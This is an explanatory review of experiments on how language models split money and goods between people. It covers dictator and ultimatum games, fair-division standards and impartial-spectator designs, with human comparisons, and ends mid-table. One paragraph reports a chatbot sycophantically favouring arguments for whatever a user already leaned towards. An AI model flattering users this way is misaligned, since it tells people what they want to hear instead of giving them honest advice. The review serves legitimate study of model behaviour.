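# Experimental evidence on how language models divide contested resources between people

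## The division tasks and the fairness standards they test

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly take part in decisions about who gets what. Since about 2023, researchers have tested how they make such decisions, mostly by adapting experiments that economists first ran on people. For an everyday example, suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, share an assistant that manages the office calendar, and both ask it for the only meeting room at three o'clock. Ana asked first, but Ben has a client arriving. The assistant is the *allocator*, whoever decides how to divide a resource, and Ana and Ben are *claimants*, people who want, need or assert a right to part of it.

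Several sensible rules apply, but they lead to different results. First come, first served gives Ana the room. A rule that favours whoever gains most probably gives it to Ben, and a coin toss ignores both who came first and who gains most. Medical ethicists have addressed the same problem for organs, vaccines and intensive-care beds. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) examines eight simple rules, including lotteries, queues, priority for the sickest and saving the most lives, and concludes that none is enough on its own. A queue favours people who hear early and can travel quickly, while a lottery treats a patient who could gain 40 years the same as one who could gain four months. The paper recommends combining several principles, though people disagree about which to combine and how much each should count.

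Requiring the allocator to be impartial doesn't help much either. According to openDemocracy, the economist Amartya Sen argued that many different principles can pass a test of impartiality, and illustrated this with three children who have competing claims to one flute.

The room is also indivisible. When two people want one indivisible thing, whoever goes without it envies the other and gets less than an equal share. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to randomise. A coin toss gives Ana and Ben equal chances of getting the room, but one of them still ends up without it.

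### Five positions for a model

Experimenters have put models in five different positions, and each one limits what the answers can reveal.

When the model is a player, it has a *stake*, meaning that a share of the resource goes to the model itself or to the one person it acts for. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku, a notional 10 dollars and asked how they would split it with another participant. The split shows how much a model gives up when a selfish option is open, but it is weaker evidence of what the model treats as fair, because self-interest and fairness both affect the amount. The economist James Konow describes the same obstacle in research on people, and reports an experiment that avoids it by comparing people who have a stake with "spectators" who have none. A model also can't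 spend the 10 dollars, so one that keeps seven may be imitating what a person would do rather than pursuing anything of its own.

An outside planner is a spectator in Konow's sense. It has no stake in the division, so a pattern in its answers is better evidence of a default rule. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, put models in this role by showing them how much each person values each good and asking for the fairest division. They took most of their problems from a questionnaire that Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, gave to students in Bonn. The largest problem has three people and six goods, any of which the planner may throw away, so there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible divisions. A model that never proposes the equal division may therefore have failed to find it, even if it would have favoured it. Offering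 a short menu of divisions removes most of that doubt.

Other studies give the model a finished division and ask the model to judge it. In *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), the model plays one of four people sharing ten items. The researchers tell it what its own share is worth to it and, in some versions, ask whether that share is acceptable. This task requires little search and shows how large a share has to be before the model accepts it. However, because the model answers as one of the recipients, a refusal could come from a strict standard or from taking its own side.

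When a model ranks people for a kidney, a flat or an urgent appointment, it can't divide the resource equally, because someone goes without. These tasks can show which facts about a person affect the ranking, such as age, prognosis or time spent waiting, and whether facts that should be irrelevant also affect it.

In the position closest to Ana and Ben's case, the model is an assistant with several *principals*, people whose instructions and interests it is meant to serve. The claims arrive as instructions, sometimes from principals of different rank, and the test shows whose instructions prevail. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers train most models as if they had only one principal.

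### Two games with money

The simplest tests use money, which both sides can value in the same way. In the *dictator game*, one player splits a sum with another, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would keep everything. Giving brings no strategic advantage, so researchers interpret it as generosity or a sense of fairness.

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who expects this offers as little as possible. Generous offers are harder to interpret than in the dictator game, because the proposer may think an equal split is fair or may only fear rejection.

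People depart from the selfish prediction in both games. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study of dictator games, which Einwiller and colleagues use as their human baseline, found that dictators gave about 28% of the sum on average. About 64% of them gave something, so those who gave handed over roughly 44% on average. In ultimatum games, proposers offer about 40% on average, according to a 2004 meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues. The 12-point gap is a rough estimate of how much the threat of rejection adds, though the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

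The 28% is only a rough benchmark. In Engel's data, people tended to give a smaller share as the sum grew, and giving also varied with anonymity and with who took part. A 2014 reanalysis by Zhang and Ortmann, summarised in FORRT's replication atlas entry *Dictator games*, found the meta-study robust with one important exception. Engel had reported no significant effect from letting dictators take money as well as give it, but the reanalysis found that this option lowers giving. The human figure therefore depends partly on the options the experimenter offers, and a comparison with a model is only as good as the match between the two set-ups.

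### Standards for dividing goods

Division gets harder when people value the same goods differently, which is the case that *fair division* studies. Here $v_i(S)$ is the value that person $i$ places on a bundle of goods $S$, $A_i$ is the bundle that person $i$ receives, $M$ is the set of all the goods, and $n$ is the number of people. The experiments assume that the value of a bundle to a person is the sum of the values that person places on its goods.

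| Standard | What it asks for | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Equitability | Everyone's own valuation of their share is equal, or as nearly equal as possible | minimise $\max_i v_i(A_i) - \min_i v_i(A_i)$ |
| Envy-freeness | Nobody prefers another person's share to their own | $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j)$ for all $i$ and $j$ |
| Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) | Any envy disappears once a single item leaves the envied share | $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\})$ for some good $g$ in $A_j$ |
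| Proportionality | Each of $n$ people gets at least $1/n$ of the total as they value it | $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(M)/n$ for all $i$ |
| Maximin share | Each person gets at least the most they could guarantee by dividing the goods into $n$ bundles and taking the worst | $v_i(A_i) \ge \max_{(T_1,\dots,T_n)} \min_j v_i(T_j)$ for all $i$ |
| Rawlsian maximin | The worst-off person is as well off as possible | maximise $\min_i v_i(A_i)$ |
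| Total welfare | The sum of everyone's valuations of their shares is as large as possible | maximise $\sum_i v_i(A_i)$ |
| Pareto optimality | Nobody can gain without someone else losing | no division $B$ has $v_i(B_i) \ge v_i(A_i)$ for all $i$, with at least one strict inequality |

The last two are standards of efficiency, and the others are standards of fairness. Total welfare, which economists also call utilitarian welfare, does not depend on who holds the value. Rawlsian maximin, named after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on how well the worst-off person does.

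The maximin share is easily confused with Rawlsian maximin. The maximin share is a minimum that each claimant could calculate from only their own valuations and the number of people, whereas Rawlsian maximin compares the claimants with one another. EF1 and the maximin share exist because the stricter standards often cannot be met when goods are indivisible, as the single meeting room shows. Amanatidis and colleagues show that people can always achieve EF1 by taking turns choosing their favourite remaining good. Whoever picks earlier in the order never envies a later picker, and a later picker's envy disappears if one ignores the earlier person's first choice. With three or more people, however, sometimes no division gives everyone their maximin share.

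### Three goods, two people

Hosseini and Khanna constructed a small problem in which different fairness standards favor different divisions. Two people, here called Ana and Ben, divide three goods, A, B and C. Ana values them at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. Each good can go to Ana, go to Ben or be thrown away, so there are 27 possible divisions, five of which matter most.

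| Ana gets | Ben gets | Discarded | Value to Ana, to Ben | Total | Standard it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | B | 35, 35 | 70 | Equitability |
| A | B | C | 45, 40 | 85 | Envy-freeness |
| C | B | A | 35, 40 | 75 | Envy-freeness |
| A | B and C | nothing | 45, 65 | 110 | Rawlsian maximin, Pareto optimality |
| A and C | B | nothing | 80, 40 | 120 | Total welfare, Pareto optimality |

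The equal division leaves Ana and Ben with 35 each, but both would be better off if Ana had A and Ben had B. Discarding all three goods would also be equal, at zero each, so equality alone doesn't ensure that either person benefits.

An allocator can avoid envy between Ana and Ben only by discarding at least one of the three goods. If it hands out all three, each person avoids envy only if they value their own share at half the total or more. Both value the three goods at 100 in total, so each needs a share worth at least 50 to them. Ana's best single good is worth 45 to her and Ben's is worth 40 to him, so each would need at least two goods, which is impossible with only three.

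The dispute is over good C. If Ana gets A and Ben gets B, neither wants to swap, because Ana values A at 45 and B at 20, while Ben values B at 40 and A at 35. If Ben also gets C, he has 65, and no other division gives the worse-off person more than Ana's 45, but Ana would prefer his bundle, which she values at 55. If Ana gets C instead, the total reaches its maximum of 120 because each good goes to the person who values it most, but Ben has 40 and would prefer her bundle, which he values at 60. Discarding C leaves neither person preferring the other's bundle, but it wastes a good that Ana values at 35 and Ben at 25.

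The weaker standards don't decide between the three ways of dealing with C. Ana's maximin share is 45, from splitting the goods into A and B with C, and Ben's is 40. All three options give each person at least their maximin share, and all three satisfy EF1. None is proportional, because no division gives both people 50. Under turn-taking, the result depends on who picks first. If Ana does, she takes A, Ben takes B and Ana takes C, which is the division with the highest total. If Ben does, he ends up with B and C, which is the Rawlsian division.

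Equitability, Rawlsian maximin and total welfare also assume that Ana's units can be compared with Ben's. If all of Ana's valuations were doubled, the "equal" division would become 70 against 35, although her preferences among the goods would be the same. The doubling would not affect whether a division satisfies envy-freeness, EF1, proportionality, the maximin share or Pareto optimality, because these compare each person's valuations only with that person's other valuations. Herreiner and Puppe set a common scale by making each person's valuations sum to 100, but an allocator facing real claimants rarely has one.

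### What people choose

The standard human comparison for these problems is Herreiner and Puppe's questionnaire. In 2001 they gave ten hypothetical problems to 267 students at the University of Bonn. Most studied economics, and the 51 law students answered only eight of the problems. Herreiner and Puppe asked each student for the division he or she considered fairest and stressed that there were no correct or incorrect answers. In eight of the problems the students acted as impartial arbiters. Students could leave goods unallocated.

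In the first problem, two people each valued one main good at close to 50, and a third good was worth 5 to either of them. Most of the students (70.4%) threw the third good away, leaving the two people with values of 49 and 48. Only 23.2% gave it to the person with 48, for values of 49 and 53, which gives one person more and takes nothing from the other. The result does not show whether the students disliked inequality or envy, since discarding the good reduces both.

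A three-person problem better separates equality from envy-freeness. One division gave everybody 45. Another gave 48, 60 and 52, so that everyone was better off and nobody envied anyone. The equal division was still the most popular, with 32.6% of the answers against 28.1%. When students could also distribute a little money, they tended to use it to equalise the outcomes. In one problem, 223 students assigned the goods in the same way. Of those, 65.9% used the money to equalise the outcomes and 15.2% used it to remove envy.

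This preference for equality has limits. When the options included 45 for everyone and a division worth 52, 48 and 51, half of the students chose the larger amounts and 9.3% chose exact equality. In another problem, 64.4% chose 32, 33 and 32, while 16.5% chose 31 each. The students seem to have accepted a small gap when it made everyone better off, and to have split when the gap grew to a dozen points. Few wanted the highest total regardless of who received it, with 9% choosing a division worth 47, 93 and 20.

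Across all ten problems, Hosseini and Khanna found that 43.8% of human answers were envy-free and 30.7% minimised inequality. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro each minimised inequality in fewer than 9% of their answers. A problem usually has several envy-free divisions but often only one equal division. The six-good problem has 28 envy-free divisions, so an answer can be envy-free without anybody aiming for that. The higher human figure for envy-freeness therefore doesn't show that people care more about envy than about inequality.

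The questionnaire is a careful but narrow benchmark, since it covers students at one German university and no real person gained or lost by their answers. Answers also varied by field of study. In one problem the two leading choices were an equal division and one that was efficient and free of envy. Among students who picked either, 68% of the law students chose the efficient one, compared with 46% of the economics students. Giving students an imaginary stake made less difference. When a problem cast them as one of the recipients, 30.0% chose the equal division, close to the 32.6% in the matching problem for arbiters. The students' written explanations mostly described procedures, typically giving each person the good they value most, so even the human answers don't neatly match a single fairness standard.

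### Why researchers repeat the question

A student fills in the questionnaire once, but a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs because it draws each word or word fragment from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At zero, the model takes the most likely continuation each time, and at 1.0, a common default, it samples from the full range. Hosseini and Khanna used a temperature of 1.0 and gave each model every problem 100 times.

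A hundred runs give a usable but coarse estimate. If an answer turns up in half of them, the true rate could plausibly lie between 40% and 60%. An answer that never turns up could still have a probability of about 3%.

Repeating one prompt measures randomness but not *framing effects*, which are changes in the answer caused by wording or presentation when the claims stay the same. Einwiller and colleagues therefore wrote ten neutral versions of their dictator-game instruction and ran each one ten times. Han and colleagues instead varied the problems and set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. They collected 1,500 responses from most of their models across 372 questions.

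Even so, the same percentage means different things for a group of people and for one model. If 33% of students choose the equal division, about a third of them consider it the fairest, but a model that chooses it in 33% of runs is answering the same question inconsistently. Ana and Ben, who will ask about the room only once, get whichever answer that run produces.

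## Dictator and ultimatum games played by language models

In 2023 Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker reported that, in some of the first dictator games run on language models, ChatGPT-3.5 tended to give away half of its money. They interpreted this as an expression of fairness. In 2024 Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Benjamin Manning published a paper on whether models could stand in for human participants. Einwiller and colleagues summarise it as confirming that GPT-3.5 and a preview version of GPT-4 can replicate results from human studies.

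Developers have since replaced those models, but the same problem of interpretation affects newer ones. A model that gives half may be making the payoffs equal, or it may be choosing the most obvious number. Dodivers and Rafai, in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, repeated the ChatGPT-3.5 experiment but multiplied the donations, which can distinguish these explanations. Suppose the dictator gives $x$ dollars out of 100 and the recipient gets $m$ dollars for each dollar given. The payoffs are equal when $mx = 100 - x$, so $x = 100/(1+m)$. Equal payoffs therefore require a gift of 20 dollars if each dollar becomes four, and 80 dollars if each becomes 25 cents. An allocator who chooses the obvious number gives 50 in both cases. One who wants the largest total gives everything when the multiplier is 4 and nothing when it is 0.25.

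### How well the even split survives rewording

Einwiller and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 (the March 2025 version), Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They varied the amount, the unit (which included litres of water and kilograms of rice) and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message). They changed one of these at a time and tried eight versions of each, collecting up to 100 answers per model in every setting. Each model answered freely and then converted its own answer into numbers, with no independent check of the conversion.

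For most of the models, offers centred on an even split under every system prompt, amount and unit. The paper plots the distributions and doesn't give average shares, but the contrast with people is clear enough, since human dictators keep more than two thirds on average. When the models didn't split the money evenly, they mostly gave away more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of it, while Qwen kept the larger share more often than the other models did.

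The models differed much more in how consistent they were. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 stayed close to half in every setting. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and to some extent Mixtral were erratic, and small changes in the wording of the instruction greatly changed how much Gemini kept. Gemini was also far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing. It became more generous with larger sums, whereas people usually become less generous.

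Short system prompts, such as one telling the model it is a helpful assistant, made little difference except to Mixtral. The long prompts that DeepSeek and Grok use in their own products had larger effects, and both made Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama more generous. (The paper is inconsistent about Llama, which it also lists among the models that did not change significantly.) Companies usually deploy assistants with long system prompts, so the default behaviour measured with a one-line prompt may differ from what users see.

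In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) made larger changes to the description of the game. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including Mistral Small 3.2, Phi 4, Gemma 3 27B and OLMo 2 13B. They used two Llama 4 models in only some of the exercises. Most models again chose a nearly even split. When the researchers disguised the task, for instance as a currency exchange, the answers shifted towards self-interest. Switching from the first person to the third also changed the answers systematically.

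Models may split the money evenly in the dictator game because they recognise the game and reproduce the answer that goes with it. Cook and colleagues found signs of this in the reasoning that some models write out before answering, which refers to known experiments and results. But disguising the game in a way that hides the social setting also removes part of the reason to share. A person who thinks they are changing currency has nobody to be fair to, so keeping more in that version doesn't show that the earlier even split was insincere or memorised.

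### What an even split says about aversion to inequality

Cook and colleagues also estimated how strongly the models avoid unequal payoffs, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the same formula to ultimatum games, writes the value that player $i$ attaches to a split as

$$U_i = \begin{cases} x_i - \alpha\,(x_j - x_i) & \text{if } x_i < x_j \\ x_i - \beta\,(x_i - x_j) & \text{if } x_i \ge x_j \end{cases}$$

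where $x_i$ is the player's own payoff and $x_j$ is the other player's. The number $\alpha$ measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other, and $\beta$ measures how much the player dislikes having more.

If a dictator gives away a share $s$ of at most half, the formula simplifies to $(1-\beta) + (2\beta-1)s$. This rises with $s$ if $\beta$ is above one half and falls if $\beta$ is below it, so the formula predicts either an even split or no gift. If a model gives half in every run, we can infer only that its $\beta$ is above one half, not how far above. Cook and colleagues allow for random error in the choices, which makes finer estimates possible, and they find a stronger aversion to inequality than human experiments usually do. Since the answers shift when the game is disguised, the estimate applies to a model with a particular prompt.

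The formula also can't explain why some models gave away most of the money. Beyond an even split, each further dollar given costs the dictator a dollar and puts the dictator further behind the other player, so a dictator with a positive $\alpha$ has two reasons to stop at half. Something other than a dislike of inequality must explain why Grok, Gemini and Llama gave more than that, perhaps a general tendency to please the other party.

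### The internal basis of giving in one small model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it divided 100 dollars with another player. They calculated its average gift from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, rather than by collecting many answers. The model gave 46.4% under a neutral instruction, 49.1% when the instruction described it as a generous decision maker, and 22.1% when the word was "selfish" instead. Its default gift was therefore already close to what it gave when described as generous.

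The researchers then looked for internal differences between the generous and selfish versions. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the activity in each layer mixes many signals. They used a sparse autoencoder to break this activity down into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable meanings. They kept the features that differed in the same direction between the two versions across nine pairs of prompts, which used different sums and near-synonyms for "generous" and "selfish", such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". From these they selected the 2,048 strongest, about 0.024% of all the features.

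To test whether the features affect the gift or only correlate with it, the researchers copied feature values from one version into the other. They focused on 328 features that are relatively more active in multi-step reasoning tasks than in quick judgements about sentiment or stereotypes. Copying the selfish values of these features into the generous version lowered the average gift by 10.3 points, over a third of the 27-point gap between the two versions. Copying 327 features associated with the quick judgements lowered it by 1.0 point, and copying a random set of matching size, drawn from unclassified features, lowered it by 0.6. This is good evidence that the reasoning-related features help cause the gift, at least in this model.

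Next the researchers combined the feature differences into a single adjustment, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activity under a neutral instruction. Adding it moved the gift towards an even split, and subtracting it moved the gift towards zero. The same adjustment also worked in other games. In a trust game, an investor sends money that triples on the way, and the recipient may return some of it. The average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% when they added the adjustment and fell to 2.8% when they subtracted it. The adjustment had almost no effect on three short arithmetic puzzles, so it doesn't just make every number larger.

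It is less clear that these features represent fairness. Zhang and colleagues classified them by the words each one makes more likely, using a hand-made list. The fairness list contains "fair" and "equity" but also "50", "half", "middle" and "split", and one of the features classified as fairness mainly promotes "intermediate" and "middle". A feature that promotes the midpoint of a range would get the same label as one that promotes equal treatment. The results on one of the arithmetic puzzles count slightly against the midpoint reading, though a single puzzle can't settle the question. In that puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles daily and covers a lake in 8 days, and the model must say when it covered half the lake. The tempting wrong answer is 4, halfway to 8, but the adjustment barely changed the model's answers.

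Zhang and colleagues also ran dictator games in which each dollar given became 25 cents or four dollars, and adding the adjustment increased giving in both. A feature set that pursued equal payoffs should pull the gift towards 80 in the first game and 20 in the second. The increase in both games is therefore weak evidence for a general willingness to give money instead, unless the model's gift in the second game started below 20.

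### Offers and rejections in ultimatum games

Some of the best recent evidence on ultimatum games comes from Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*. They asked six models to propose a split and, separately, to state the lowest share they would accept, with $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 at stake. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. They planned at least 50 runs for each combination, started each run afresh, and discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers.

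| Model | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

People offer about 40% in the ultimatum game. Two of the models offered far more, and GPT-5 mini offered almost nothing. The threat of rejection can only add a reason to give, so a model that always gave half as a dictator should offer at least half in the ultimatum game. Most of these averages are below half. The studies used different models and prompts, so their results can't be compared directly, but the offers vary too widely for language models to follow a general rule of offering half.

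The acceptance thresholds vary just as much. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder accepts a share $s$ below one half only if $s \ge \alpha/(1+2\alpha)$. Mistral's average threshold would imply an $\alpha$ of about 7, whereas GPT-5 mini's would imply one close to zero, as for a responder who cares only about money. The thresholds are easier to interpret than the offers, because an offer also reflects how likely the proposer thinks rejection is. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* nevertheless uses average ultimatum offers to estimate $\beta$, the dislike of having more.

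Each model's answers were mostly consistent when the sum and pair of players stayed the same, except for Mistral's and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5 mini's. Most of the variation came from changes in the set-up. Four of the models offered a smaller share as the sum grew, and Llama 3.2 3B's offer fell by an average of 13 points for each tenfold increase. Gemma offered a larger share as the sum grew, and GPT-5 mini's share didn't change with the sum.

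Llama 3.3 70B's offers depended even more on whose money it was. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that in the 10-dollar game it offered about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person. Its overall average of 44% is close to the human average, but it combines two very different answers. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.2 3B also offered less when advising a person, by 5 to 13 points, while Gemma and Mistral showed no clear change. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examines what people consider appropriate in both games when a model plays for them.

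Lower offers weren't necessarily better advice. In the 10-dollar game, GPT-5 mini advised people to offer another person only 3% or 4% on average. Araujo and Uhlig assume that people reject anything below 25%, in which case a proposer who followed this advice with another person would lose about nine tenths of what they could have earned. Mistral erred in the other direction in one run, advising a person to keep one dollar and give nine to an AI to make acceptance more likely. In many of their explanations, the models justify generosity as a precaution against rejection and mention fairness mainly as a way to get the offer accepted.

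Araujo and Uhlig conclude from these explanations that models copy published experimental results little, if at all. That seems too strong because, as they acknowledge, an explanation doesn't reliably show how the model arrived at its number. GPT-5 mini's explanation, that a rational responder accepts any positive amount, is also a textbook answer, though from game theory rather than from experiments on people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Most models steered towards sadness or disgust rejected more offers, as people do in similar experiments, and the paper suggests that this may reflect how widely researchers have studied and described the ultimatum game.

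### Splitting money between two other people

These games don't show how a model divides money when it has nothing to gain or lose. Economists use the impartial-spectator design to study this in people. Two workers do a task, and only one receives a bonus, which goes either to the better performer or to the winner of a random draw. A third person, who has no stake in the outcome, learns how the bonus was decided and may move some of it to the other worker.

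Because the experimenter controls the source of the inequality, a pair of decisions can reveal a spectator's principle. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) defines three such principles. An egalitarian always equalises, transferring $(w_H - w_L)/2$ if the workers start with $w_H$ and $w_L$. A libertarian never transfers anything. A meritocrat transfers more as luck plays a larger part, and equalises when luck alone decided the result. For example, if one worker has a four-dollar bonus and the other has nothing, a meritocrat would transfer two dollars if the bonus was won by luck and nothing if it was earned.

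Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that participants in the United States and Norway accepted much more inequality when it came from merit rather than luck, while making redistribution costly hardly affected their choices. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. In *Fairness Across the World* (2025), Almås, Cappelen and colleagues found that the meritocratic view was most common in the West and that the libertarian and egalitarian views had substantial support in many countries. Because people differ in these ways, a model's choices can't be marked right or wrong against a single human answer.

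Luck and effort are also harder to separate outside the laboratory. *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) points out that earlier experiments mostly used luck that had nothing to do with performance, such as a coin toss. In its own experiment, luck can also enter through unequal opportunities, because multipliers make one worker's effort count for more. A meritocratic spectator then has to estimate the probability that the better performer lost, which a small difference between the multipliers can change a lot. An odd answer from a model to such a problem could reflect an unusual principle or a misjudged probability.

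Few published results use a language model as the spectator. The clearest example is a project by Damiano Paoli of the University of Bologna, described in the AEA RCT Registry's *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (2026). In a completed first study, people reviewed decisions by human and AI spectators and could pay a small fee to learn the source of the inequality and change the division. They overruled the AI no more often than they overruled humans. The registration originally listed ChatGPT-5 as the AI spectator, but this was changed to ChatGPT-4.1 the day before the intervention began (AEA RCT Registry, 2025).

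That result concerns people's willingness to accept a model's decision, and the registry entries don't report how the model divided the money. The second study, registered in August 2026, should help fill this gap. It plans to have 300 people and 300 AI agents each decide one case of merit and one of luck, with only a 4-0 or 2-2 split allowed. These spectator choices are a secondary outcome, but they would show which principle the model follows. If an AI agent splits both bonuses evenly, it could be following an egalitarian principle or just favoring equal amounts. If it splits the lucky bonus but not the earned one, a tendency to favor equal amounts can't be the whole explanation.

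Models can also influence human spectators by advising them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) let people consult a chatbot before making choices in 30 tasks, including redistribution and dictator games. The chatbot favoured arguments for whatever the person was already inclined to do, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up, on average across the tasks, 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. That average doesn't show which division the chatbot tended to favour.

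Two other experiments come closer to testing merit and impartiality, though neither separates luck from effort as the spectator design does. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues asked three language models to assign responsibility and reward to people who had worked on a joint task. An actual contribution is what somebody did, while a counterfactual one depends on how the result would have changed if that person had acted differently. If Ana and Ben both push a stalled car that either could have moved alone, each makes an actual contribution, but the car would still have moved if one of them had not pushed. The title's finding about responsibility suggests that models would base their judgments on the pushing, and a similar rule for rewards would favour visible effort even when it made no difference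 to the result.

In a workshop poster, Dong, Ma and colleagues surveyed four open models about income distribution, using Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose without knowing their own place in society. Phi-4 tended towards equality, while Gemma 3 favoured outcomes with higher total welfare or more risk. Because the chooser might end up in any position, it cannot knowingly favour itself, but its choice also depends on its attitude to risk. A model that accepts inequality in this setting may give less weight to the worst-off, or it may just have a higher tolerance for risk.

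### Prior claims on too little money

People can also have a claim to money before anyone divides it, as the creditors of a bankrupt firm do. What economists call the bankruptcy problem arises when an estate is too small to meet every claim. Suppose an estate is worth $100, Ana has a valid claim to $30 and Ben has a claim to $120. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes four established rules, which divide the money as follows.

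| Rule | How it works | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Everyone gets the same fraction of their claim | 20 | 80 |
| Constrained equal awards | Everyone gets the same amount, up to their claim | 30 | 70 |
| Constrained equal losses | Everyone falls short by the same amount, but nobody gets less than zero | 5 | 95 |
| Talmud | With two claimants, each gets what the other doesn't claim, and they split the rest equally | 15 | 85 |

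Ana claims only 30, so the Talmud rule gives Ben the undisputed 70. Ben claims the whole estate, so nothing is undisputed for Ana, and the two split the contested 30 equally. With more than two claimants, the rule requires every pair to divide their combined award in this way. It resembles equal awards when the estate is small and equal losses when it is large.

The problem would make a good test for models because different rules give different answers even though everyone values money in the same way. A split of 50 each would give Ana more than she is owed, so a model that simply halved the money would not respect the claims. Equal awards favour people with small claims and equal losses favour people with large ones, so a model's choice between them would show what it treats as equal. Researchers don't seem to have published tests of language models on this problem.

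### From the model's own money to other people's

Without such tests, an even split in the dictator game is weak evidence that a model also divides fairly between other people. A model loses nothing by giving money away, since it couldn't have spent it. It also can't settle a dispute between Ana and Ben by giving up its own share, because whatever it gives to one of them comes from the other. Llama 3.3 70B's willingness to hand over nearly everything largely disappeared when it advised a person and the money belonged to somebody else, which weakens the inference further.

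An even split may also be correct in the ordinary dictator game for a reason that doesn't apply when people's claims differ. The players have done nothing to earn the money and the model knows nothing about them, so their claims are equal, and equal shares satisfy both egalitarians and meritocrats. The principles conflict only when one person has worked harder, needs the money more or has a prior claim, and the ordinary game includes none of these differences.

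Llama 3 70B has been tested both with and without a stake in the division, which allows a rough comparison. In Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games, it tended to give half or more. When Hosseini and Khanna asked it to divide goods between other people, it rarely minimised inequality. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, similarly found that several models, when told to be fair, tended to put collective welfare ahead of equal benefits. Goods that people value differently are harder to divide than cash, so Llama may have given some unequal answers because it failed to find the equal division. A cleaner test would have one model divide the same sum of money with and without a stake in it, as Konow did with people.

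## Dividing goods among people as an outside planner

An outside planner has nothing of its own to give away, so generosity can't explain how it divides goods between other people. Hosseini and Khanna put GPT-4o (the May 2024 version), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro in this position, using the ten problems from Herreiner and Puppe's questionnaire. They gave each model one problem at a time, let it answer in its own words, and then prompted it to restate its chosen division in a fixed format. All four models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

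The table shows how often the answers met each standard across the ten problems.

| Standard | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equitability | 30.7% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Envy-freeness | 43.8% | 40.9% | 51.1% | 25.8% | 38.6% |
| Rawlsian maximin | 34.4% | 33.3% | 24.1% | 13.6% | 14.4% |
| Total welfare | 12.4% | 24.3% | 17.0% | 36.2% | 16.8% |
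| Pareto optimality | 45.8% | 68.7% | 54.1% | 71.0% | 39.7% |

The four models don't follow a common rule. GPT-4o is close to people on envy-freeness and Rawlsian maximin, while Llama reaches the highest total about three times as often as people do. All four rarely minimise inequality.

Because one division can meet several standards, Hosseini and Khanna also ranked the exact combinations by how often they occurred. The most common among people was perfect equality alone (12.4% of answers), followed by envy-freeness alone (9.9%). GPT-4o and Claude most often chose divisions that met Pareto optimality but none of the fairness standards (20.4% and 14.9%). Llama's most common combination was the highest total (30.8%), and Gemini's was envy-freeness alone (19%). Another 27.9% of Gemini's answers met none of the standards, about twice the rate for people or the other models.

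Hosseini and Khanna point out that equality conflicts with Pareto optimality in nearly all of these problems, so a planner who equalises gives up a gain that somebody could have had without making anyone else worse off. A model might therefore avoid equal divisions because it dislikes waste, even if it also dislikes inequality. But people faced the same trade-off and still chose equality nearly four times as often.

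### An equal division that almost no run proposed

In one four-good problem, the students' most popular answer gave three people 45 each. GPT-4o proposed that division once in 100 runs, and the other models never did. The three people, here called Ana, Ben and Cara, value the goods as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
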